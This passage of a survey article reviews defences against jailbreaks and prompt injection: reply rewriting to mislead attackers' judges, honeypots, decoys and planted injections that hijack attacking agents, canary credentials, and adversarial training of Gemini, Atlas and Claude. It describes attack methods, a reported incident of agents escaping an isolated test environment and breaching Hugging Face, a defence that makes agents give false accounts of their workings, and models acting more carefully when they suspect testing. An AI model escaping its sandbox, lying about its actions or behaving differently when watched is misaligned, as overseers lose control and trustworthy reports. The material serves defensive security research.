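| ActorBreaker | 37.1% | 20.1% | 34.2% | 2.5% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 24.1% | 15.1% | 18.5% | 5.0% |
| X-Teaming | 73.0% | 58.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Average | 58.3% | 40.4% | 42.4% | 8.6% |

Because D-Judge is designed to mislead judges, the team measured success by checking GPT-4o's final reply in each attack before D-Judge reworded it. The 8.6% is therefore the share of attacks that ended with a harmful answer from GPT-4o. D-Judge would not have removed the harmful content from those answers, and might have made them more direct.

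The team also rebuilt all five attacks around the same score-guided procedure. This makes the attacks easier to compare, but some may now depend more on the judge than their original versions did, which would favour D-Judge.

D-Judge also lowered X-Teaming's success rate on other target models, from 88.6% to 20.1% on Llama 3.3 70B, from 60.4% to 7.6% on Gemini 3 Flash, and from 11.0% to 2.6% on GPT-5.4. On a small Llama 3 model, the five attacks' average success rate was 45.6% with no defence, 17.0% with Circuit Breakers, 10.7% with D-Judge and 3.0% with both. Circuit Breakers retrains the model to avoid harmful answers, so the two defences act on different parts of the attack.

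### Better judges and longer searches

D-Judge gave less protection when the attacker used a newer judge, kept searching after an apparent success, or switched to PAIR or TAP. The PAIR and TAP tests used requests from AdvBench.

| Attack | ASR without D-Judge | ASR with D-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming, with a judge told that replies may be reworded | 72.2% | 17.0% |
| X-Teaming, continuing after the maximum score | 73.0% | 30.8% |
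| X-Teaming, GPT-4o judge with a four-point scale | 51.6% | 6.4% |
| X-Teaming, Gemini 3 Flash judge with the same scale | 59.8% | 25.3% |
| X-Teaming, GPT-5.4 judge with the same scale | 65.2% | 34.8% |
| PAIR | 64.0% | 30.0% |
| TAP | 80.2% | 36.0% |

Warning the judge about rewording made no difference, but changing the judge model did. On the same scale, X-Teaming succeeded against D-Judge more than five times as often with GPT-5.4 as the judge as with GPT-4o. An attacker can make this change just by paying for a better model.

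Letting the attack continue after a maximum score raised its success rate from 17.0% to 30.8%. About three-quarters of D-Judge's protection remained, which suggests that D-Judge disrupts the search as well as ending it early. Gong and colleagues tested the newer judge and the longer search separately, so an attacker who used both might do better still. An attacker could also have a model restate every reply in a neutral tone before scoring it. This might undo much of D-Judge's effect, but the team didn't test it.

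They trained a second rewriter to make replies sound less harmful, in case future judges learn to discount exaggerated wording. X-Teaming still succeeded only 34.8% of the time. Alternating between the two rewriters might make the scores harder to interpret, since an attacker couldn't correct for a bias that kept changing direction.

Like false successes, D-Judge offers little protection against a prompt the attacker has already found on another model, as Gong and colleagues accept.

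### What rewording costs ordinary users

D-Judge changes replies to all users, so its effect on ordinary requests matters more than it would for a defence that acts only after an alarm. On MT-Bench, a set of ordinary conversations scored by a language model, GPT-4's average score fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10 with D-Judge. Its writing score fell from 9.65 to 8.25 and its humanities score from 9.95 to 8.65, while coding rose slightly and maths stayed the same. Some of the decline may not reflect worse replies, since D-Judge is trained to change how judges score text.

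IFEval avoids this problem because it doesn't use a model to judge replies. By its strictest measure, GPT-4 followed every instruction in 77% of prompts with or without D-Judge. Aligner, another system that rewrites replies, lowered this to 39%. But neither benchmark tests what happens when D-Judge removes caution that a user needs. If an employee asks whether an email is safe to open, "it looks genuine, but check with the sender" is much better advice than "open it". The equivalence check should stop D-Judge from replacing the first reply with the second, but it sometimes makes mistakes.

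The rewriter takes about 5.4 milliseconds per token. It averaged 1.5 attempts per reply in ordinary conversations and 2.5 in attacks. For a 400-token reply, rewriting adds about 3.2 seconds in an ordinary conversation and 5.4 seconds in an attack, not counting the time for the check. The user also can't read the reply as the model writes it, because D-Judge has to check the complete rewrite first.

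### HoneyTrap: keeping the attacker busy

Li and colleagues call HoneyTrap's four components agents, though none of the components uses tools to carry out a user's task. Two of them delay and mislead the attacker. A third records each question, the tactic behind it and the stage of the attack, and the fourth, a coordinator, uses this record to adjust how strongly the system responds.

HoneyTrap is meant to answer a question normally if it seems harmless. In the example about a president's supposed addiction, its estimated probability that the user was malicious rose from 9% to 34% and then 55% over three turns. In the scam letter example, it might answer an opening question about persuasive writing honestly, then give vague answers when the user asks how to impersonate a bank.

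The 100 hostile and 100 harmless test conversations had 3 to 10 turns each. The hostile ones used seven tactics, including role-play, false arguments and gradual changes of topic. They came from a prepared collection, so the main test didn't include an attack program that could adapt its attacks to HoneyTrap's replies.

### What HoneyTrap's measures count

In the main tests, a language-model judge scored each reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (highly harmful). A conversation counted as a successful attack if any reply scored at least 4. Li and colleagues also introduced two measures of deception:

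Mislead Success Rate (MSR) = conversations with at least one reply scored exactly 2 ÷ all conversations

Attack Resource Consumption (ARC) = tokens used across all turns of all conversations ÷ number of conversations.

MSR doesn't measure whether anyone was misled. Li and colleagues treat a score of 2 as a sign of deception, but on Gong and colleagues' similar scale, an honest warning or a general answer can also score 2. Because 2 is a low score, an attack program using the same judge would record the attempt as a failure. That may prolong an attack, but it wouldn't create the false successes that ProAct relies on. A conversation with one reply scored 2 and another scored 5 would count as both misled and successfully attacked.

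Longer replies raise ARC even if the attacker gives up just as early. Li and colleagues compared defences over conversations of equal length, so their results show that HoneyTrap used more tokens per conversation but don't show that it kept attackers engaged for longer. The defender also has to pay for the extra text. HoneyTrap took 1.2 to 1.5 seconds per exchange, which would add little more than a minute to an automated search of 50 attempts.

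### HoneyTrap's results

The table compares HoneyTrap with the best result from four other defences, which all add instructions to the prompt. The defence with the best result sometimes differed between the two measures.

| Model | Best other ASR | HoneyTrap's ASR | Best other MSR | HoneyTrap's MSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.4% | 6.4% | 24.3% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4 | 11.8% | 5.7% | 27.6% | 59.0% |
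| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 14.0% | 28.6% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26.4% | 9.4% | 32.0% | 67.0% |

Compared with the best alternative for each model, HoneyTrap reduced attack success by 36.9% to 64.4%, with an average of about 49%. The paper claims 68.77%, but that figure probably includes the weaker alternatives, since comparing HoneyTrap with the average of all four gives about 68%. On the two GPT models, HoneyTrap's lead is five or six conversations in 100, which could be due to chance.

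The ARC figures are also inconsistent. The paper claims an average improvement of 149.16%, but reports advantages of 38.7% to 62.3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 57.1% on GPT-4 after 20 turns. Elsewhere it says attackers needed 19.8 times as many resources.

Li and colleagues' own figures show that HoneyTrap did not have the lowest attack success rate with other judges, although they say those judges confirmed that it did. When a DeepSeek model judged a sample of conversations, the rate was 7% for HoneyTrap and 2% for Self-Reminder, which tells the model to act responsibly. Human raters gave 6% for HoneyTrap and 5% for Self-Reminder. HoneyTrap did have the highest MSR with both the DeepSeek model and the human raters.

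In what the paper calls an adaptive test, the attacker put the whole attack into one carefully written prompt. Success rates ranged from 2% to 17%, depending on the model and tactic. These prompts might be harder to detect because they don't build up gradually. But they were written without knowledge of HoneyTrap, so the test doesn't measure how it would perform against an attacker who recognised its vague answers and changed tactics.

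The models are also old. The versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 date from 2023, and those of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 from 2024. Newer models might resist more of the attacks without HoneyTrap, and newer judges might recognise more of its empty answers.

On the harmless conversations, average helpfulness scores ranged from 7.06 for Llama 3.1 to 8.38 for Gemini and 8.39 for GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues conclude that HoneyTrap doesn't reduce quality, but they give no scores for the same models without it. Most of the conversations began with standard benchmark tasks, so they don't test how HoneyTrap responds to users whose harmless questions look suspicious.

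*Active Honeypot Guardrail System* takes a similar approach, but adds questions meant to make users reveal their intent. With GPT-4o as the protected model, its defence success rate was 98.05%, compared with 19.96% for the model's own safeguards. However, every test conversation was hostile, so a system that treated every user as an attacker would have scored 100%.

### Missed attacks and harmful answers

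D-Judge changes replies from the first turn, so it can disrupt an attack that no filter detects. But if the model writes a usable scam letter, the attacker still receives one. HoneyTrap would try to replace the letter with something useless, but only if it had detected the attack by then. If the attacker's questions all seemed innocent, HoneyTrap would answer them normally and give the attacker accurate feedback.

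A company could use D-Judge on every reply and also filter out harmful ones. The filter should check each reply before D-Judge rewrites it, since the rewording makes harmless text look dangerous to filters as well as to attackers' judges. A visible refusal would still give the attacker some accurate feedback.

Neither system would stop the email attacker. D-Judge changes the assistant's words but not its actions, so the assistant could still forward the invoices. HoneyTrap looks for malicious users, but the user here is an innocent employee.

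### Distorted scores in honest tests

D-Judge's rewording can mislead safety testers as well as attackers. In one-step tests, 56.4% of its rewrites passed the equivalence check and raised the StrongREJECT rubric score. The figure was 55.7% for JailJudge, another method of scoring jailbreaks. Llama Guard's verdict changed from safe to unsafe for 58.4% of rewrites.

In an outside comparison of several companies' models, one protected by D-Judge might rank as less safe than a more dangerous model without such protection. If a company added D-Judge between two rounds of testing, its model could appear less safe in the second round even though it had become harder to attack. Business customers who screen replies with Llama Guard could also block harmless ones.

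The version that makes replies sound less harmful creates a worse problem, because a company could use it to improve its safety scores while its model gave out the same dangerous information. Even a company that didn't intend to deceive anyone might come to rely on those scores.

D-Judge rewrites every reply, so trusted testers would need the original text instead of a list of replies to ignore. They could run an attack through D-Judge, as a real attacker would, and then score the original replies, as Gong and colleagues did. The company would have to keep the originals away from attackers, who could use them to get the accurate feedback that D-Judge is meant to remove.

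Researchers without the company's help could have people rate the reworded replies. The raters would have to judge what a reader could do with each reply and ignore how willing it sounds. Even then, they couldn't tell what D-Judge had changed.

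## Decoys and planted instructions against attacking agents

Some attackers give a language model hacking tools and let it break into computers on its own. This attacking agent chooses its next step based on what it reads, such as web pages and server messages. A defender who controls that text can mislead the agent, as the email attacker misleads an employee's assistant. Defenders can also leave fake passwords, files and tools where only an intruder or a hijacked agent should touch them. All the evidence below concerns agents with tools, and nearly all of it comes from test systems rather than real attacks.

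### Mantis: answering a break-in with an injection

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) introduced Mantis, a program that adds decoy services to the computer it protects. One decoy is a file server that accepts anonymous logins, and another is a login page with an obvious database flaw. Agents tend to try these weaknesses early because models learn from public hacking exercises, where both are common. Mantis can also hide a note in a decoy's greeting to make the decoy sound vulnerable.

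When an agent breaks into a decoy, Mantis adds an injection to the decoy's next reply. Waiting until then gives the defender some evidence that the visitor is hostile. Pasquini and colleagues also found that agents were easier to steer once they had made some progress. The injected message is that the agent has almost succeeded and needs to take one more step. Formatting codes hide this message from a person looking at the screen, but the agent reads the raw text.

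The extra step depends on the defender's goal. In a tarpit, the agent goes to a file server with endless folders. Each time the agent opens a folder, Mantis creates new subfolders with promising names and repeats the instruction to keep searching. In a counterstrike, the agent downloads and runs a program that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine.

The main tests used three attacking agents. All three ran on GPT-4o, and two also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The targets were three practice machines with weaknesses that were very easy to exploit. An attack succeeded if the agent retrieved a secret file within 30 rounds.

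| Attacking agent | Successful attacks without Mantis | Successful attacks with Mantis |
|---|---|---|
| PentestGPTAuto | 56 of 60 | 7 of 180 |
| AutoPenAgent | 53 of 60 | 2 of 180 |
| HackingBuddyGPT | 25 of 30 | 2 of 90 |

Mantis also trapped the agent or took control of its machine in about 95% of runs. The targets were easy to attack, which made the test harder for Mantis because an agent could quickly find the real weakness instead of the decoy. Most of Mantis's failures began when an agent mistyped its attack on the fake login page, gave up and moved to a real service. The decoy file server worked better because the agent only had to log in anonymously.

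A tarpit can also make an attack more expensive. When Mantis filled each folder with thousands of subfolders, the agents had to process much longer inputs. The added expense was greatest for PentestGPTAuto, because it puts recent results back into its prompt, and smallest for HackingBuddyGPT, because it cuts off long inputs. An attacker could therefore avoid much of the expense by limiting input length.

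These results are from 2024, and the agents had no dedicated defence against injection. Developers have since trained models to resist planted text. RL-Hammer and PISmith, for example, at first scored 0% against two GPT-5.6 models, and Mantis's handwritten instructions might do no better. A defender could train a model to write stronger instructions, as attackers have done. But Pasquini and colleagues accept that Mantis depends on models remaining vulnerable to injection. Any training that protects the email assistant would also protect an attacking agent built on the same model.

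### Planted text and decoys in 2026

A newer technique, context bombing, uses the attacking model's own safety rules to stop it, so it works even if the agent doesn't obey planted instructions. Next to passwords and keys, the defender plants a request that those rules forbid, such as one for help with a biological weapon, and the model stops work when it reads it. Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026) reports that researchers at Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, often stopped AI hacking agents this way on Amazon's cloud service. The technique doesn't work on models without such safeguards, and attackers can run those models on their own computers.

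*Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, describes a study of a wider range of models. Prinos, Brush and Denton compared 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 human security testers. The paper concludes that deception still works on AI attackers, but for different reasons than on people. Because the study counted decisions, it doesn't show how many complete attacks deception would have stopped.

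### Cloak, Honey, Trap: preparing the ground in advance

A defender can also plant misleading text before any attack begins, rather than waiting for a break-in as Mantis does. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes 15 techniques for doing this, most of which don't use prompt injection. The paper's open-source tool, CHeaT, inserts the text into files and other data on a network.

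| Part | What the defender plants | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cloak | Misleading notes and unusual characters around important data | The agent overlooks the data or treats it as trivial |
| Honey | Fake services and credentials designed for language models | The agent reveals that it is there and that it is a model |
| Trap | Endless leads, too many choices, false logs or untrusted code | The agent goes in circles, gives up or exposes the attacker's machine |

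The techniques exploit behaviours that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues observed in GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 or found in earlier research. Agents favour textbook weaknesses, so a defender can lure them with an obvious one. They are easy to distract because they often follow one lead until it runs out. They can also lose track of earlier findings; PentestGPT, for example, keeps only the last five commands in its chat history. Some rare tokens also caused certain models to produce nonsense.

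The honey techniques include fake credentials containing Unicode characters that a person and a model read differently. The two will therefore copy the same credential differently, so when somebody tries to use it, the version they enter can show whether a model read it.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues report that the defences protected all 11 of their practice machines. This is a strong result but a small sample, and they assumed that no person would step in if the agent got stuck. They argue that human help would remove the speed advantage of using an agent. That is true for someone attacking thousands of computers, but an attacker targeting one company would have time to check on the agent now and then.

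Later work tries to identify the model behind an attack. The traps in *Say Shibboleth* (2026) ask an agent for its identity as a routine step and get it to write text whose style a classifier can recognise. Agents told to lie gave a false name in 92% of runs. The classifier still identified the right model in 77% of those runs, compared with 81% when agents were not told to lie. A small deployment recorded real attack attempts, including one from an agent running DeepSeek-V4.1. Knowing the model could help a defender choose the planted text most likely to work on it.

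### Putting the decoy in the attacker's way

An agent can avoid a decoy without recognising it if it finds what it needs elsewhere. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) set up a mock records service with a debug page that leaked a real access key. He added decoys in other places, including a backup file with a fake key. In both tests with decoys, a small model found the real key, exported the records in six requests and never touched a decoy.

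Ghifiardi then put the fake key on the debug page itself. If a client tried to use this key, known as a canary credential, the system would block that client for 15 minutes. He used a model with four billion parameters to run 20 attacks on each of three versions of the service.

| What the debug page did | Attacks that exported records | Attacks in which the system blocked the agent |
|---|---|---|
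| Leaked the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Returned an error | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Showed the fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Fixing the leak alone prevented every theft, so the fake key added no measurable protection, though it did show the defender which client was attacking. The 95% figure may be too high for real attacks, because Ghifiardi told the agent which pages to look at. A more capable model might also be more suspicious of a key on a debug page.

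In a separate test on Google's cloud, a login to a decoy service triggered a block within about 0.3 seconds, even though the attacker held a valid key. Another client still completed all 100 of its requests. Such a fast, narrow response would be useful against an agent that can try many routes in a few minutes.

Decoys normally produce few false alarms because honest users have no reason to touch them. But in another of Ghifiardi's tests, the system blocked a legitimate agent that read the debug page and used the fake key from it, even though the agent's instructions already contained the correct key. This happened in only one run, with a small model, but a company whose own agents explore its systems can't assume that everything that touches a decoy is hostile.

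### Fake tools inside the agent

A company can also put decoys inside its own agent to detect when an injection has taken control. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) gives the agent three fake tools, including one named as a tool for sending data to an attacker's server. It also plants five fake credentials and watches for them in every tool call. A third check compares the settings of each call with a list of approved values, such as known bank accounts and email domains. The checks run before the tool does and add less than 50 milliseconds.

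The main tests placed 128 attacks in each of AgentDojo's four environments, so each model faced 512. The attacks were in English, Kurdish, Arabic or a mixture of English and Kurdish.

| Model | Attacks that raised an alarm | Alarms from fake tools | Alarms from the approved list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6% | 15 | 120 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.5% | 59 | 127 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.8% | 0 | 105 |
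| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.8% | 8 | 106 |

The models ignored many of the attacks, which left AgentShield nothing to detect. Rassul and Rashid therefore emphasise its detection rate on successful attacks, which was 117 of 129 on GPT-4o-mini and 125 of 125 on GPT-5-mini. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper seems to use more than one definition of success. Elsewhere it reports that no attacks succeeded on GPT-5-mini in 512 undefended runs, and that only 10% did on GPT-4o-mini.

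AgentShield raised no false alarms when GPT-4o-mini performed 97 ordinary tasks five times each. Rassul and Rashid treat these as 485 separate tests and estimate that the true rate is below 0.8%. That estimate is less certain because the tasks were repeated, and Rassul and Rashid didn't measure false alarms on the other models. An approved list could also cause more false alarms in a real office, where employees often write to new people.

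Most of the detections came from the list, which isn't a decoy. The fake credentials raised no alarms in the standard tests because the agents didn't browse the files that contained them. The fake tools could catch an attacker who wants to export everything, but the email attacker needs only the ordinary tool for sending mail. If his message made the assistant forward the invoices to his own address, the list could stop it. If it made the assistant send them to an approved contact who shouldn't see them, AgentShield would detect nothing.

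Rassul and Rashid also wrote 48 attacks by hand to get around the traps, some with full knowledge of the defence. AgentShield caught all 43 successful attack runs on GPT-4o-mini, but missed 5 of 17 on Llama and 2 of 24 on DeepSeek. Some attacks warned the agent that a fake tool was a trap, yet agents still called the fake tools 87 times across the tests. That is a good sign for the defender, but an automated search could keep rewording the attacks until the agent used only real tools and approved values.

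### Lying about how an agent works

Some attackers want to copy an agent's harness, the software that plans its work, coordinates its models and manages its tools. *Agent Harness Distillation* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that adds questions about the agent's working methods to ordinary tasks. The attacker asks several times, keeps the details that most answers share, and has a coding agent build a copy.

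Cui and colleagues' defence adds a standing instruction to the agent's prompt. The agent must complete the user's task correctly but invent a plausible, false account of how it did so. They tested this on Claude Code, Hermes and Oh-My-Pi, each running on GPT-5.6-Terra and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and compared the agents' answers with internal logs that the attacker couldn't see. The defence reduced the average share of details that matched the logs from 83.3% to 47.7%, while task accuracy stayed at about 81% to 82%.

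The defence's effect varied widely between agents and models. The share fell from 73.9% to 28.3% for Oh-My-Pi on DeepSeek, but only from 93.9% to 77.6% for Hermes on the same model. In a wider comparison of five models, the overall average fell only from 69.1% to 60.9%. GPT-5.6's average fell from about 58% to 32%, while DeepSeek-V4's fell only from 93% to 92%. The defence is only an instruction, so its effect probably depends on how consistently each model follows it.

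Cui and colleagues expect contradictory answers to make a reliable copy impossible, but their attack keeps only details that most answers agree on. If the agent gives varying false answers mixed with some correct ones, this voting could remove the false details and keep the true ones. A consistent false account might therefore work better. The percentages measure the accuracy of the stolen description, which may not predict how well a copy built from it would perform.

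The instruction also makes the agent treat any request about its internal workings as attempted theft. If a customer asks why the email assistant contacted a supplier, she might get an invented explanation. This is worse than a refusal, since she may need a truthful answer to find out whether somebody hijacked the assistant.

### What OpenAI recommended after the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to solve a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet from their isolated test environment. On 10 July, one agent found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the site. It posted the credentials on a message board where other agents could find them. The agents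 breached Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July.

The agent's habit of testing credentials would have made it vulnerable to decoys. If one of the 14 credentials had been a canary, the test might have alerted Hugging Face a day before the breach. Other agents could also have set off more alarms if that credential had been shared with them.

OpenAI discussed the incident at the Black Hat security conference on 6 August. Cox (2026), in *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach*, quotes OpenAI as recommending "honey tokens and deception" to slow down attacking agents. Honey tokens are fake credentials or data that raise an alarm when used. OpenAI argued that an agent would lose time considering whether each credential it found was real or would lead to an investigation.

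After the Hugging Face breach, SANS, a security training organisation, also advised companies to deploy fake accounts, credentials and servers widely. It noted that the early signs of the breach had each been too weak to trigger an escalation. An alarm from a decoy is easier to interpret than thousands of minor oddities in a log.

Ghifiardi's tests support the claim that decoys can detect agents, but there is less evidence that uncertainty slows agents down. CounterCraft's *Deception Made OpenAI’s List of Countermeasures. Here’s Why* reports that OpenAI's agents sometimes continued after recognising that a target was outside their task. CounterCraft considers this an advantage for defenders, because such agents will also touch things they suspect are decoys. But an agent that continues despite its suspicions won't lose much time to them. CounterCraft and Cox's company, Tracebit, both sell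 deception systems, so they have a commercial interest in recommending them. CounterCraft also calls contact with a decoy a foolproof alert, but Ghifiardi's legitimate agent is a counterexample.

Cox says Tracebit can't tell whether context bombs would have stopped the agents. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards for the tests, so a bomb that relied on them would have failed, but the model might still have refused because of its training.

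### Harmless agents and innocent machines

Planted text can mislead any agent that reads it. Mantis limits this risk by waiting for a break-in, but text planted in advance is there for every visitor. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues put theirs in places such as page comments and unused settings, where it shouldn't disturb human users, but a search engine's agent or the defender's own maintenance agent may still read it. A context bomb next to a password could stop a maintenance agent that needs the password. Hidden instructions could also set off another company's injection filter, because many malicious injections appear in the same parts of a page.

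A company can reduce these problems by keeping planted text away from its own agents' normal work and by giving the agents' operators a list of where it is. But if the agents themselves receive the list, an attacker who hijacks one may be able to get it.

Mantis's counterstrike is a form of hacking back, and it raises more serious questions because it takes control of somebody else's computer. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation and makes no general exception for victims of an attack. The attacking agent's owner hasn't agreed to give the defender access, even though the agent runs the program itself. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge the legal and ethical concerns, and they ran their experiments on isolated machines.

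A counterstrike may hit a computer that doesn't belong to the attacker. If Hugging Face had used one in July, it might have taken control of part of OpenAI's research system, although nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack. Some attackers work through hijacked computers, whose owners are victims too. A careful attacker can also run the agent in a locked-down environment, where a counterstrike would achieve little.

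A tarpit is less intrusive because the agent stays on the defender's server, but if the agent runs on a stolen key, a tarpit that drives up the cost of the attack would add to the key owner's bill. A temporary block like Ghifiardi's avoids this problem. It also does less damage when the alarm is false, because a legitimate agent can resume work after 15 minutes.

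## Training agents against automated attackers

Filters and decoys don't make the agent itself harder to hijack. A developer can also train the agent to ignore planted instructions, using the same kind of attack program a criminal might use. The results below all come from agents with tools, mostly in simulated environments, and many are from developers testing their own models.

### The hardening cycle

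To harden the email assistant, its developer prepares practice cases, each with a user's task, an attack goal and a simulated mailbox. An attack program such as RL-Hammer or PISmith writes injections for these cases, and the developer keeps the ones that work. The developer then trains the assistant on the attacked cases, runs the attack program against the new version, and repeats the process.

The assistant has to learn more than refusal. It can refuse a jailbreak because the request itself is harmful. But a user who asks for a summary of the morning's messages still needs that summary when one message contains a prompt injection.

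In supervised fine-tuning, the assistant learns to copy the actions it took when the same mailbox was clean. In reinforcement learning, it attempts each attacked task itself and earns the reward

*R* = *U* × (1 − *I*),

where *U* is 1 if it completes the user's task and *I* is 1 if it carries out the injected one. It earns 1 only if it does the first without the second.

Each new version of the agent makes some of an attacker's stored injections useless. An attacker who sends injections by email may mistake these failures for unread messages. But attackers keep their attack programs and can use old injections as starting points for new ones. The developer also has to finish training before release, while attackers can search the finished model for weaknesses for as long as it stays in service.

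### Gemini before and after training

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 against automated attackers. The researchers wrote varied conversations involving tools and private information, then used three attack programs, TAP, Actor Critic and Beam Search, to find injections that worked. A fourth program used those injections to produce many thousands more.

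To get examples of correct behaviour, the team added a warning against revealing private information and kept the responses in which the attack failed. A classifier removed any that still tried to follow the injection. The team trained Gemini on the remaining responses and also used reinforcement learning.

The table shows how often the best injection from each attack program made Gemini send a user's passport number through a tool. The injections were tested in conversations that the attack programs had not used, and an automatic check looked for the number in the tool call. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

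| Tool | Attack | ASR on Gemini 2.0 | ASR on Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' success rate fell by about 47 percentage points on average. The average fall was 85 points for Beam Search, which adds strings of odd tokens, but only 26 for TAP, which writes ordinary language, and an attacker is free to choose TAP. Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than Gemini 2.0, and Shi and colleagues think this partly offset the benefit of training, because they had found that models better at following instructions can be easier to attack.

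Gemini 2.5 looked much more resistant when tested with old injections. On 1,799 prompts with injections written for Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's resistance if they had tested only these injections. Training also did not clearly lengthen the search for new injections. TAP used 2,160 queries to build its best calendar injection for Gemini 2.5, compared with 4,320 for Gemini 2.0.

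The warning helped more than the training in one of these tests. With the warning, TAP's success rate in the calendar case was 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. However, the warning closely matched the attack, since it told the model not to reveal private information, which users sometimes want an assistant to share. Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning would do worse against attacks that need several tool calls. They also used the same attack programs for training and testing, so the results don't show how Gemini would do against a different kind of attacker.

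### OpenAI's attacker for its browser agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar cycle for Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT can click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack the browser agent. This attacker can send a draft injection to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would reason and act. The attacker can then revise the draft and try again.

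OpenAI can see the agent's full reasoning, which it doesn't show outsiders, and it hopes this advantage will help it find attacks before criminals do. It says its automated attacker can steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter instead.

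OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently work best, and uses records of those attacks to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. By December 2025 it had given all Atlas users a version trained this way, but its post included no success rates. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that the updated agent detected the injection and alerted the user. An OpenAI spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful attacks. Stopping one known attack is weak evidence of progress, as Gemini's results against old injections show.

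OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with an instruction hierarchy, which teaches a model to give some sources of instructions priority over others. Wen and colleagues still achieved a 72% success rate against GPT-5 with RL-Hammer.

### Success rates by number of attempts

Anthropic has published more detailed figures, though most measure the combined effect of a model's training and any extra safeguards around it. For Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. For Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, which describes the model's safety tests. For Opus 5, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the system card, which compares the model with several others on a Gray Swan test.

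| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, as reported by Anthropic | 15 | 2.0% |
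| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, as reported by Anthropic | 1 / 15 | 3.1% / 20.0% |

Opus 4.6 resisted every coding attack but usually failed in a graphical interface if the attacker had enough attempts, so much depends on the setting. Persistence also helps attackers, though less than it would if attempts were independent. The attack success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7% on one attempt to 63% after 100, whereas independent attempts would have raised it to 99%. Some cases seem to resist repeated attacks, as with the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested.

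On the same 15-attempt test, the attack success rate was 30.4% for GPT-5.6-Terra and 43.9% for GPT-5.6-Luna. The attacker that *Climbing the Hill* trained in stages succeeded more often against both models with only ten attempts. It faced different tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an attacker trained for a particular target could also raise the 2.0% success rate against Opus 5.

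Added safeguards explain much of the improvement in browser tests. According to VentureBeat, attacks on a browser agent running Opus 4.8 succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that the success rate fell from 8.0% to 1.4% with improved safeguards. That rate is the share of individual attacks that succeeded. Because Anthropic's attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, the share of environments in which at least one attack worked could be much higher.

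The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. This is a strong result, but it is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2% of scenarios. Attacks on Opus 4.8 had also all failed across 129 environments, with safeguards on and extended thinking off, so the test may no longer be hard enough to separate the best models.

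Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) says the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test it reports. The card also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In agent tests without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model evaluated. So a model can get better at resisting prompt injection without getting better at refusing malicious requests from users.

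Test results may also become harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did. If an agent is more careful when it suspects a test, it may resist a larger share of injections in testing than in real use.

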